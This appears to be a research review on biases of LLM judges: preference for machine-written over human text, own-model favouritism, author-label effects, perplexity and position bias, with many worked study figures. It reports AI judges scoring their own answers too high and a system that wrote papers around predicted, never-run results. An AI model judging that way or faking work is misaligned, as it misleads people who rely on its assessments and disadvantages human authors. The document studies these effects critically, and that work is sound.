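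### One text under two names

Changing the author's name is the only design here in which quality is certain to be equal, because the text is the same. Any consistent difference in score must come from what the evaluator believes about the author. The main limitation is that this measures only the effect of the name, and an evaluator that ignores names may still strongly prefer machine style.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants and found that people rated creative writing roughly 6% lower on average when told that AI had written it. LLM judges' scores also shift when the prompt names an author.

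Without a group that sees no label, an experiment can't distinguish a bonus for human work from a penalty for AI. Zhang and Gosline included such a group in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), which used advertising and campaign texts by professional writers and by GPT-4. Readers who saw no label rated the AI texts higher. Disclosing who wrote each text narrowed the gap but didn't reverse it, and nearly all of the change came from readers rating human work higher once they knew a person had written it. Learning that AI was involved made no difference. The two studies may disagree because people expect different things from a story and an advertisement, but either way, labels put machine text at a disadvantage unrelated to the text itself.

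Guerra and colleagues used a similar design, in which judges scored the same answer with and without seeing what six other "people" had said about the question. When all six were right, the odds of a higher score rose by 89% for Mistral-7B and fell by 28% for Gemma-2-9B. The odds also fell for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, but by less. Averaging over the judges would have hidden most of this variation, so the effects of names are also best reported for each judge separately.

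### Blind expert panels

Researchers most often use a panel of human experts as the anchor, assuming that the panel gives no bonus to machine text. Hiding who or what wrote each text makes this assumption more believable because it removes the direct effect of the label.

However, raters can guess. If they mark a text down by a certain penalty whenever they think a machine wrote it, the panel's gap between machine and human text is too low by

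penalty × (share of machine texts they take for machine − share of human texts they take for machine)

Suppose raters deduct 0.4 points from any text they suspect is machine-written. If they suspect 90% of machine texts and 10% of human texts, they underrate machine text by 0.32 points relative to human text, so blinding has removed only a fifth of the bias. If they suspect half the texts from each source, the penalties cancel. Blinding can therefore work even when raters have suspicions, as long as those suspicions are unrelated to the texts' actual sources.

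Whether that holds depends on the raters. *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024) found that ordinary readers identified the source of poems correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With equal numbers of each kind of poem and the same 0.4-point penalty, that would give machine poems an advantage of only about 0.03 points. At the other extreme, *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that the majority vote of five annotators who often use language models for writing was wrong about only one of 300 articles, so removing the name from an article hides very little from raters like these.

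Choosing raters is difficult because experienced readers are usually the best judges of quality, but they are also increasingly likely to have used language models themselves. The GRE raters in the study by Zhong and colleagues had not been told that any of the essays came from machines. That advantage is now difficult to reproduce, because a rater today may suspect any essay.

A researcher can estimate the two shares in the formula by asking raters to guess each text's source after scoring it. The penalty is harder to estimate. A rater who dislikes an essay may decide because of that that a machine wrote it, so low scores for suspected essays don't prove a penalty. Assigning names at random gives a better estimate, though readers may react more strongly to a printed label than to their own suspicion.

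Blinding also does not stop raters from liking or disliking the style itself, as with the GRE essays. Careful instructions might reduce this effect, as might criteria that require raters to point to specific evidence in the text.

### Later outcomes

Sales, citations and the amount of editing a text needs are external criteria in the traditional sense, like success in college. Their advantage is that they are not scores. Using one as an anchor requires assuming that texts of equal quality have equal outcomes on average, regardless of who or what wrote them.

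Sales and citations are unlikely to track quality in the same way for human and machine text. The same book sells more copies under a known author's name, and a publisher may promote a human author but not a model. Readers may value a text less when they learn that a machine wrote it, so the label effect may bias these measures too. Citations take years to accumulate, and by then developers have replaced the model. Both measures also depend on how many texts there are. If models produce a thousand competent articles on a topic, each may get little attention even though its quality is no lower.

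The amount of editing a text needs before publication is a closer measure of quality, and it is available within days. An editor who doesn't know the source can record the number of changes needed per thousand words and how serious each one is. This anchor probably favours machine text, because surface errors are easy to see and count, and machine text has few of them. An invented reference or an argument without substance may take an hour to discover and still count as a single change. Recording the editor's time would help if the editor checks the references.

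Because of Millsap's result, a researcher should also compare the sources' average outcomes and not just ask whether the judge predicts them equally well.

The anchors will often give different estimates. Suppose the judge scores machine text 0.8 points above human text, and the estimated bonus for machine text is 0.1 points from correct answers, 0.4 from style rewrites and 0.5 from a blind panel. The real advantage of machine text would then be 0.7, 0.4 or 0.3 points. Some of the spread is expected, since the first anchor concerns factual answers and the second only style. The rest means that at least one assumption is wrong, and we can't tell which from the judge's scores. For cases like this, Wallin and Huang recommend reporting how the conclusion changes with the assumption instead of picking the model that fits best. Here, machine text is ahead under all three anchors, so that conclusion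 is safer than any particular figure for its lead, unless the anchors share a bias.

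## Do LLM judges prefer machine-written to human-written text?

The best-known experiment on this question uses human choices as its anchor. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each described every item, and the same five made the choices. The prompts asked which product or film to recommend, or which paper to include in a literature review, rather than which text was better written.

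Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written what. They saw only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written description:

| Writer | Item | People | Models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% | 17 |
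| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The model figures are averages, but on products all five models differed from people in the same direction. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) recalculated the results from the raw counts and found gaps of 26 to 59 points across the ten combinations of writer and chooser.

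Salesmanship doesn't seem to explain this. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also tested a prompt that left out the product's title and didn't ask for a description that would attract buyers. GPT-4 chose its own descriptions over human ones 88% of the time with the original prompt and 87% with the plainer one.

### Noise, missing answers and position

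The product result is much stronger than the other two. Six assistants are a small sample of human taste. If individual preferences had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of six people would have a standard error of about 6 points. The 12-point gap for films would be only two standard errors from zero, while the 53-point gap for products would be almost nine.

The two columns also count undecided answers differently. The 2024 version includes "no preference" answers in the total when it calculates the percentages for human judges, but it leaves out cases where a model failed to choose. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, people chose the machine version 114 times and the human version 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. The machine version's share is therefore 46% with the undecided answers included and 53% without them. If the published figures have the same share of undecided answers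 and count them the same way, dropping them would cut the 11-point gap for these abstracts to about 3 points.

Random error could account for much of the remaining gap on papers and films. Suppose GPT-4's abstracts really are a little better than the human ones, and people choose them 61% of the time (0.45 logits). A judge with the same opinion of the abstracts but about a third as much random error would choose them 78% of the time (1.27 logits), as the models did, without any bias towards machine text. Random error can't explain the product result, though, because it pulls choices towards 50% but never past it, and people and models were on opposite sides of 50%.

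Position bias also pulls the machine text's share of choices towards 50% in this design. Many language models tend to pick whichever text comes first, or in some cases second, so Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. A model that always picked the first text would therefore choose the machine version exactly half the time. Żatuchin examined 27 sets of choices with recorded positions. In the median set, the model picked the same position in both orders for 40% of the pairs, and in one set it did so for 84%.

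If position decides 40% of pairs and a model picks the machine text in 80% of the others, its overall rate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%. The models' rates on products were well above 50%, so position bias probably made their preference look weaker than it was. The 80% shouldn't be read as the model's true rate for all pairs, though, because position probably decided the pairs where the model had little preference.

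### Do human choices mark quality?

The gap between LLM and human judges equals the LLMs' bias towards machine text minus the humans' bias towards it, so attributing the whole gap to LLM bias assumes that the human judges had none. The gap between e-rater and the GRE raters has the same structure.

Yu and colleagues responded to the study with a letter in the same journal, *Addressing the Broader Implications of AI-AI Bias in Decision-Making Systems*. *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), by Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, makes the assumption explicit by defining the bias as the amount by which models' preference for machine text exceeds people's, and treating the assistants' opinions as the ground truth. Kulveit and colleagues respond to the possibility that models simply write more effectively by arguing that "effective" has no clear meaning unless the aim is to communicate with people. They are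 worried about precisely those descriptions that only other models find persuasive.

This argument is good for products, because people write product descriptions for human buyers, and an assistant that shops for someone should choose what that person would want. The people in the study couldn't see who had written each text, so they weren't reacting to a label. The human texts weren't a weak comparison either, since online sellers often pay professionals to write them. Laurito and colleagues add that if machine prose contained real signs of a better product, human readers ought to notice them too.

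One reason to doubt the assumption is that the people were research assistants, not shoppers, and their choices had no consequences for them. They may have disliked a style that they associated with advertising or chatbots, which would be a bias of their own. People also miss things, and the 2024 version concedes that models may be "superhuman" shoppers that pick up signs of quality people overlook, though it considers this unlikely. It called the evidence of bias clear for products but inconclusive for papers, because an abstract is a sample of how the whole paper is written, so its style is fair evidence.

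Because both descriptions in a pair are of the same product, the models can be compared with a 50% baseline instead of with human choices. A chooser who cared only about the product would pick the machine-described one half the time. By that standard, people chose GPT-4's product descriptions 14 points too rarely, and the models chose them 39 points too often. Using human choices as the baseline attributes the whole 53-point gap to the models. For papers, the human baseline errs in the other direction. People were 11 points above 50% and the models were 28 points above it, so subtracting the human rate from the models' rate leaves only 17 points.

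The 50% standard assumes that both descriptions are equally informative. This is plausible for products, because the models wrote from a list of facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. It's less plausible for films, because the models got only a title and a year and had to rely on what they had learned in training. The prompt for products also required a choice even if the two descriptions were practically identical. A very slight but consistent preference can therefore produce a rate of 89%, so the rate measures how consistent the preference is, not how many points it would add to a score.

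The experiment is therefore good evidence that machine-written descriptions made these models more likely to choose a product. It is weaker evidence about judges that score writing. GPT-4 may write better product descriptions than sellers do, in which case a judge asked which description is better written should choose GPT-4's more than 50% of the time.

### Machine-written papers and polished papers

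Peer review is closer to scoring, because the reviewer has to evaluate the text itself. For *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1, which had generated the ideas for the machine papers, also acted as the reviewers, scoring every paper from 1 to 10. Machine papers averaged 6.21 and human papers 5.94. In pairs with the same keywords, the machine paper scored higher in 66% of cases and the human paper in 26%. The pass mark of 6 fell between the two averages, so a small gap in scores became a large gap in acceptance rates, 78% against 49%. The machine papers also did better when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 did the reviewing, so the result doesn't depend on DeepSeek models reviewing papers written by DeepSeek models.

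Li and colleagues first compared the reviewer's scores with real ICLR scores and found a correlation of .50. People wrote all the papers in that comparison, so it couldn't show whether the reviewer scores machine-written papers fairly.

The machine-written papers had very little value as research, whatever their scores, because nobody ran the experiments. To save time and money, the system predicted the results and wrote the papers around the predictions. A reviewer who sees only the text, whether human or LLM, can't tell that this happened, so the scores may have been a fair assessment of the text.

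Li and colleagues had people compare 15 pairs of papers, each with one human paper and one machine paper. People preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine paper in 33.3%, which matches 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements and would mean two judgements per pair. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so it's weak evidence that they prefer the human papers. These 15 pairs also had the largest score gaps in favour of the machine paper, so they were the ones where the LLM reviewer was most likely to have made a mistake. People clearly didn't share its preference on these pairs, but we can't tell from them how often people and the reviewer would disagree across all 100 pairs.

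In the polishing experiment, Li and colleagues compared versions of the same human papers. A language model rephrased the papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. The more of a paper the model polished, the higher the score. The originals averaged 5.69, and the versions with 40% of the text polished averaged 5.94. That rise of 0.25 points is nearly as large as the gap between human and machine papers.

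Polishing leaves the method, data and results unchanged, but it can change the quality of the paper, because reviewers are also supposed to reward clear writing. Many ICLR authors write in a second language, and a rephrased paragraph may state a definition more precisely or make it clearer which result supports which claim. If so, some of the 0.25-point increase is deserved. Human experts could score both versions to estimate how much, and papers polished by people would again be a useful control.

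Before polishing, the polished papers also averaged 5.69, below the 5.94 average for all human papers. If the researchers chose papers that had scored low, part of the rise could be regression to the mean when they were scored again, but that wouldn't explain why scores kept rising with more polishing.

Li and colleagues link the preference to features of the prose. Machine papers were shorter and less repetitive, and used longer words. The share of distinct words was 43% in machine papers and 26% in human ones, but part of this difference arises because the machine papers were shorter. The share falls as a text gets longer, since common words recur. After polishing, the human papers scored higher and were closer to the machine papers on most of these features. This is equally consistent with a bias towards machine style and with a real improvement in the writing.

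A second pattern is harder to attribute to better prose. Human papers with more words such as "risk" and "bias" in the abstract got lower scores, while machine papers with more of these words got higher scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the machine papers presented such topics more positively. If they're right, the reviewer marks papers down for an unfavourable message, which would hurt human authors whose work exposes problems. But the pattern is only a correlation, and the human papers on these topics may have differed from the rest in other ways.

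### When experts have already compared the work

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models write much better. A judge's preference for their text is therefore more likely to be justified, so independent expert comparisons matter more.

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff grade each result against a rubric, using the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% would mean the task is ready to automate. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart that was so crowded it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), covers six models, none of which met the employee standard.

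Grades like these could support a more direct test of bias than the product experiment. If a model preferred its own cluttered chart to the designer's simple one, it would be disagreeing with task experts who had a detailed standard. The result would still depend on that standard, because a rubric written for Epoch's employees measures fit with Epoch's taste in charts as well as accuracy. The test would also need to have the model compare the human work with other models' output, to show whether it favoured its own work or machine work in general.

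*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared machine feedback on unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. An LLM judge and a group of former journal editors each compared the reviews blind, and both preferred the machine reviews in the large majority of cases. Claude wrote the machine reviews and GPT-5.5 judged them, according to *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026). The researchers whose papers were reviewed rated most of the human reviews highly, so the human reviews weren't poor.

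GPT-5.5 and the editors both preferred the machine reviews, and the simplest explanation is that those reviews were more useful. Their agreement doesn't rule out bias, though, because GPT-5.5 could still favour machine reviews by a wider margin than the editors did, as the LLM judge in Tutone and colleagues' creativity study did with machine stories on most dimensions. GPT-5.5 and the editors might also both be too impressed by a long, orderly list of comments. The study didn't follow the papers to publication, so it can't show which reviews improved them more.

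### Do judges reward text they find predictable?

The leading explanation for a shared preference among models doesn't require a judge to recognise machine text at all. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a finished text, it can calculate how probable each token was. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

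Lower perplexity means a text is more predictable to a model. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and with a probability of one quarter, it is 4.

Language models mostly choose probable tokens, so a model's text has low perplexity under that model. Because developers train different models on much of the same data, one model's text also tends to be fairly predictable to another. People choose less predictable words. If LLM judges give higher scores to predictable text, they will favour machine text even if they can't identify who wrote it.

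Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the last step with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbot answers to the same question. They had models judge the same pairs and grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the models chose the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more often, and their choices usually depended on perplexity more than people's votes did. The pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches models to make good answers probable, and that a surprising text may concern something the judge doesn't understand well.

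But every answer in that dataset came from a language model, so the study shows only that judges favour the more predictable of two machine texts. Applying this to human text is an extrapolation. The main models were also weak by today's standards. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, though they found the same tendency in several Llama models.

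Later work suggests that predictability is part of the explanation. Awuni and colleagues measured it for judges scoring text from their own model family and from others. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which gives perplexities of 2 and 4. Adding predictability to their statistical model reduced the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%. They warn that this doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. Good writing may be easier to predict, in which case adjusting for predictability would remove some real differences in quality along with the bias.

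*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a weaker link. When an LLM judge chose between answers in different languages, its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4. Predictability would then account for 9–16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, so language affected its choice in some way beyond predictability.

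*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* argues that familiarity isn't a substantial cause of judges' preference for their own text, because little preference remained after adjusting for quality and severity. Scores also changed when the researchers changed only the author's name, which doesn't affect how predictable a text is. This shows that judges respond to names, but they may still respond to predictability when no name is given.

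The product experiment doesn't fit a simple version of the explanation either. A model's own text is usually the most predictable to it, so the model should prefer that text most. But in the 2024 version, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones 89% of the time and its own over human ones only 74% of the time, and Żatuchin found no reliable extra preference for a model's own text in the published data. Either GPT-4's descriptions had some other quality that all the models favored, or the preference depends on how predictable a text is to language models in general.

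A better test would compare two judges' scores for the same text, which can be predictable to one judge and surprising to the other. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of the text's quality, so if the difference in scores tracked the difference in perplexity, that would be evidence that predictability itself raises scores. But the subtraction also removes the effect of any predictability common to both judges, and a preference for machine over human text that all models share would have to come from that common part. To measure this effect, researchers would have to make texts more or less predictable and have people confirm that their quality had not changed.

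## Do LLM judges favour their own model's text, or its name?

A judge has own-model preference if it scores its own model's text higher than the text's quality and the judge's severity explain. This helps that model beat others, so a company that uses its own model as the judge would benefit. If all models share a preference for machine text, human writers are at a disadvantage, but no model gains an advantage over another.

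A judge can also score its own model's text highly for two innocent reasons. Suppose two judges with no favouritism score answers out of 10. Model A writes better answers than model B, and judge A is more lenient than judge B:

| | Model A's answers | Model B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 |
| Judge B | 6 | 4 |

Judge A gives its own model's answers 8 and the other model's answers 6, while judge B gives them 6 and 4. Both judges find a 2-point gap because the answers from judge A's model are better, and judge A's scores are 2 points higher than judge B's because judge A is more lenient with everything. The difference in differences removes both effects, (8 − 6) − (6 − 4) = 0, leaving no sign of self-preference.

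### Five models choosing between descriptions

In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues on products, papers and films, the same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them. Żatuchin used this overlap to look for own-model preference. The analysis allows for some models' text being more popular with every chooser, and for some choosers picking machine text more often whoever wrote it. What remains is the average rate for models choosing their own text minus the average rate for the other combinations:

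| Item | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

The own-model premium pooled over all three is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). By comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 41 to 59 points more often than people did. Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of reassigning which chooser counted as a text's "own" model, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large as the observed one. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

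Each pairing of chooser and writer has quirks that affect all of its choices. For example, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54% of the time in one run and 70% in another, with far more invalid answers in the second. The 21,828 choices are therefore not independent, and treating them as if they were would have wrongly put the premium 3.9 standard errors from zero. More choices from the same five models can't average out these quirks. By Żatuchin's calculation, eight models making 200 choices per pairing would detect a 5-point premium about as reliably as five models making 3,000.

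In this experiment, a model's text always competed with human text. A judge that already picks machine text 90% of the time can't pick its own much more often. The models are also from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

### Preference within model families

Awuni and colleagues had judges choose between answers from four rival model families. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures preference for a family, not for one model. Each comparison has one win to give, so a strict judge awards as many wins as a lenient one, and severity drops out. Quality remains, and it accounts for much of the gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others:

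| Family | Gap in points | Due to quality | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 16.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 5.8 | −2.6 | 8.4 |
| Llama | 5.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Yi | −0.4 | −8.0 | 7.6 |

Once answer quality is accounted for, Qwen and Yi favour their own answers by the same amount. Qwen looks heavily biased partly because its answers are better, which explains about half of its gap, and Yi looks fair because its answers are weaker. All four gaps that remain after this adjustment are statistically significant, and they average 6.7 points.

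The quality adjustment relies on the judges themselves, so Awuni and colleagues checked it with human votes. Adding the votes to the analysis didn't reduce the preference. However, the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items, so they may have missed small differences in quality.

Position bias probably makes the 6.7 points an underestimate. The judges reversed their choice in 55% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and each reversal counts as a tie. Among the pairs where the order made no difference, the preference was 21 points. But those pairs came disproportionately from judges that reversed less often, so 21 points isn't a better estimate for the whole panel.

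### Low scores, high ranks

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their practice. The same models then judged the answers without seeing which model wrote them. Each judge scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria and then ranked the eight answers to each question.

The table compares how each judge evaluates its own answers with how the other seven judges evaluate them. The fourth column is derived from the published ranks and win rates.

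| Judge | Difference in score | Rivals beaten, own ranking | Rivals beaten, other judges' rankings | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.32 | 89.5% | 48% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.75 | 93.7% | 62% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.67 | 73.7% | 56% | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.02 | 99.4% | 86% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.64 | 30.2% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.55 | 56.8% | 47% | 0.68 |
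| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.09 | 59.8% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.00 | 18.8% | 14% | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their rivals. Both results are possible because Terra was a severe judge overall. The published averages imply that Terra gave its own answers about 3.7 and the other judges gave them about 4.4. If Terra gave its rivals' answers 3.0 on average, and the other judges gave them 4.1, Terra would be harsher on its rivals than on itself. It would then rank its own answers above theirs, and the difference in differences would be −0.75 − (−1.1) = +0.35 points in its own favour. GPT-5.6 Sol showed much the same pattern in K-Bench.

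Ranks avoid this problem because every judge assigns the same eight places. The 93.7% still partly reflects quality, since the other judges also ranked Terra's answers above most rivals. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rivals, but the other judges ranked them above 86%. The number of places a model gains in its own ranking, compared with the other judges' rankings, removes the effects of both quality and severity. This gain is positive for all eight judges and averages 1.22 places.

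Ranks can exaggerate a judge's preference for its own answer. Eight almost equally good answers must still fill eight places, so a slight preference can move an answer several places. Five of the models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, so GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of almost three places could correspond to a small difference in points. A judge that moves its own answer up also pushes its rivals down, which makes the other judges look harsher than they are. If all eight judges had equally strong preferences for their own answers, this second effect would account for an eighth of the average gain.

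Ansari and colleagues had not finished a blind review by physicians, so the study can't show which judges were right. A model also tends to favour the same medical advice when it answers a question and when it judges the answers. It may rank its own answer first because of that advice, even if it would rank a rival's answer with the same advice just as high.

### Judges that can't see their own mistakes

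When a model judges its own wrong answer to a maths problem better than a correct one, it may be favouring its own text, or it may be unable to solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that just can't solve the problem should pick either wrong answer over the correct one about equally often, so own-model preference is measured by how much more often the judge picks its own.

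For example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%. The figure for other models' wrong answers was about 43%, leaving a 19-point preference for its own. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 33% and other models' with 38%, so its apparent favouritism disappeared.

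Across 37,448 comparisons, this baseline explained 89.6% of the measured preference. The remaining 10.4% is an average over very different judges. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers on MMLU by 23 points, while GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior news summaries by about the same amount. The baseline could also remove too much, because the study included several sizes of Qwen and Llama. If some of the replacement answers came from another model in the judge's family, subtracting the baseline would also remove any preference for that family.

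A shared belief might still explain the leftover preference, since a judge had already found its own wrong answer convincing when it gave it. Roytburg and colleagues made this less likely by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, which produced similar though less precise results. But *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images without telling them who wrote each answer, and found that their preference for their own answers was stronger on average when those answers were wrong. One would expect this if a model repeats its own mistake when it checks the answer.

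Belief may also explain a result that seems to conflict with Żatuchin's. In a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model. Żatuchin applied the same analysis to the published figures and found an own-model premium of 14.8 points. But when a model writes a passage to answer a question, it writes what it already believes, so preferring the passage is the same as agreeing with it. The product descriptions in Laurito and colleagues' experiment all came from the same facts, so belief could affect the results much less.

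### Grading with an official answer

If favouritism is strongest when a judge doesn't know what is correct, providing the correct answer should weaken it. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade each other's answers against the official marking guidance. These are the average scores as a share of full marks:

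| | Luna's answers | Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Luna as judge | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Sonnet as judge | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Both judges scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, Luna by the wider margin. The difference in differences is −0.009, so the two judges together show no sign of own-model preference. Because the study used only one model from each company, it can't separate preference for a model from preference for its family, and two models are too few to rule out either in general.

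A list of criteria probably makes little difference to own-model preference. When Ansari and colleagues dropped their five criteria and asked only for an overall ranking, the average gain was 1.26 places, about the same as before. Those criteria included accuracy and completeness but did not supply the accurate answer. Lin found that removing the detailed criteria hardly affected agreement between judges as long as they still had the official answer. Removing that as well cut the agreement coefficient from .89 to .63. However, Lin didn't report whether own-model preference appeared without the official answer, so whether having that answer reduces the preference needs a direct test.

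It is also little help with essays, which have no official answer. Whatever guidance they had, Lin's judges gave all six sets of model-written essays nearly the same scores. Either the essays were about equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, so the scores provide little evidence about favouritism in judging prose.

### Why the estimates disagree

The studies report their results in different units, but several can be converted to the share of comparisons that a judge's own side wins. Ansari and colleagues' gain of 1.22 places among eight answers is 17 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for Awuni and colleagues and 1.9 for Żatuchin. Some of this difference comes from the studies' designs. Ansari and colleagues' judges compared rival models' answers and could favour their own exact text. Awuni and colleagues' judges also compared models' answers but never saw their own, so the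 closest text a judge could favour came from another model in its family. In Żatuchin's data, every machine text was compared with a human one.

The choice of judges matters at least as much. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three did neither. The judges compared pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer, whichever answer was shown first, in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

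The baseline is how often a judge picks a given answer in both orders when two other models wrote the pair. Either answer can be the "given" one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently. It corrects for position bias, because a judge that follows position rarely picks the same answer twice, but not for how appealing the judge's own answers are. If every judge favours LongCat's answers slightly more than those answers' scores suggest, the method counts this as self-preference. Such differences are likely, because the two scoring models agreed only moderately (rank correlation .66). Comparing each judge with the other 19 on the same pairs would remove them.

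*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* did make that kind of correction. Its ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored their own and one another's selections, so no model's prose style could influence the scores. Before any correction, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale, and Qwen3.6 35B scored its own 0.90 lower. Nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections highly, which explains much of its gap. With controls for selection quality and judge severity, the models' average preference for their own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly everything the same two scores.

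The average effect can be near zero even when individual judges have strong preferences in opposite directions. When the analysis let the effect differ between judges, its standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.6 points. The task also excludes the writing itself, which is the most likely cause of own-model preference in essays.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested newer models on actual prose. Three models wrote 90 texts, including academic explanations and general essays, and scored them all from 0 to 10. Adjusted for each judge's severity and each writer's quality, GPT-6.1 Sol's scores for its own texts were 0.34 points too high, Gemini 4 Argon's were 0.55 too high, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 0.28 too low. With only three models, these estimates are not independent. If Claude scored Gemini's texts especially harshly, for example, all three would shift.

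Still, the same companies' models tend to show high or low own-model preference across studies. OpenAI's models favoured their own work in K-Bench, the medical study and Popov's study. Claude Sonnet models had a negative preference in two studies and one of the smallest positive preferences in the medical study. Own-model preference therefore remains in some judges after controlling for quality and severity, but it isn't a general property of language models. An average over judges is a poor guide to whether a particular judge is safe to use, and the next model from the same developer may behave differently.

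### One text under several names

Giving a judge the same text under different names keeps the text's quality and the judge's severity fixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* did this with the story selections. The prompt described each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, and half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points out of 7 compared with the "other" label, whether or not it was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with no label, six of them gave higher scores to text labelled as their own and lower scores to text labelled as another model's.

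The effect also appeared with research proposals, but it was smaller, and its direction depended on the criterion. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on topics such as healthcare and the war in Ukraine, with ten versions of the author's identity. Three of the four agreed less with statements when the prompt named that model as the author than when it named nobody. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more.

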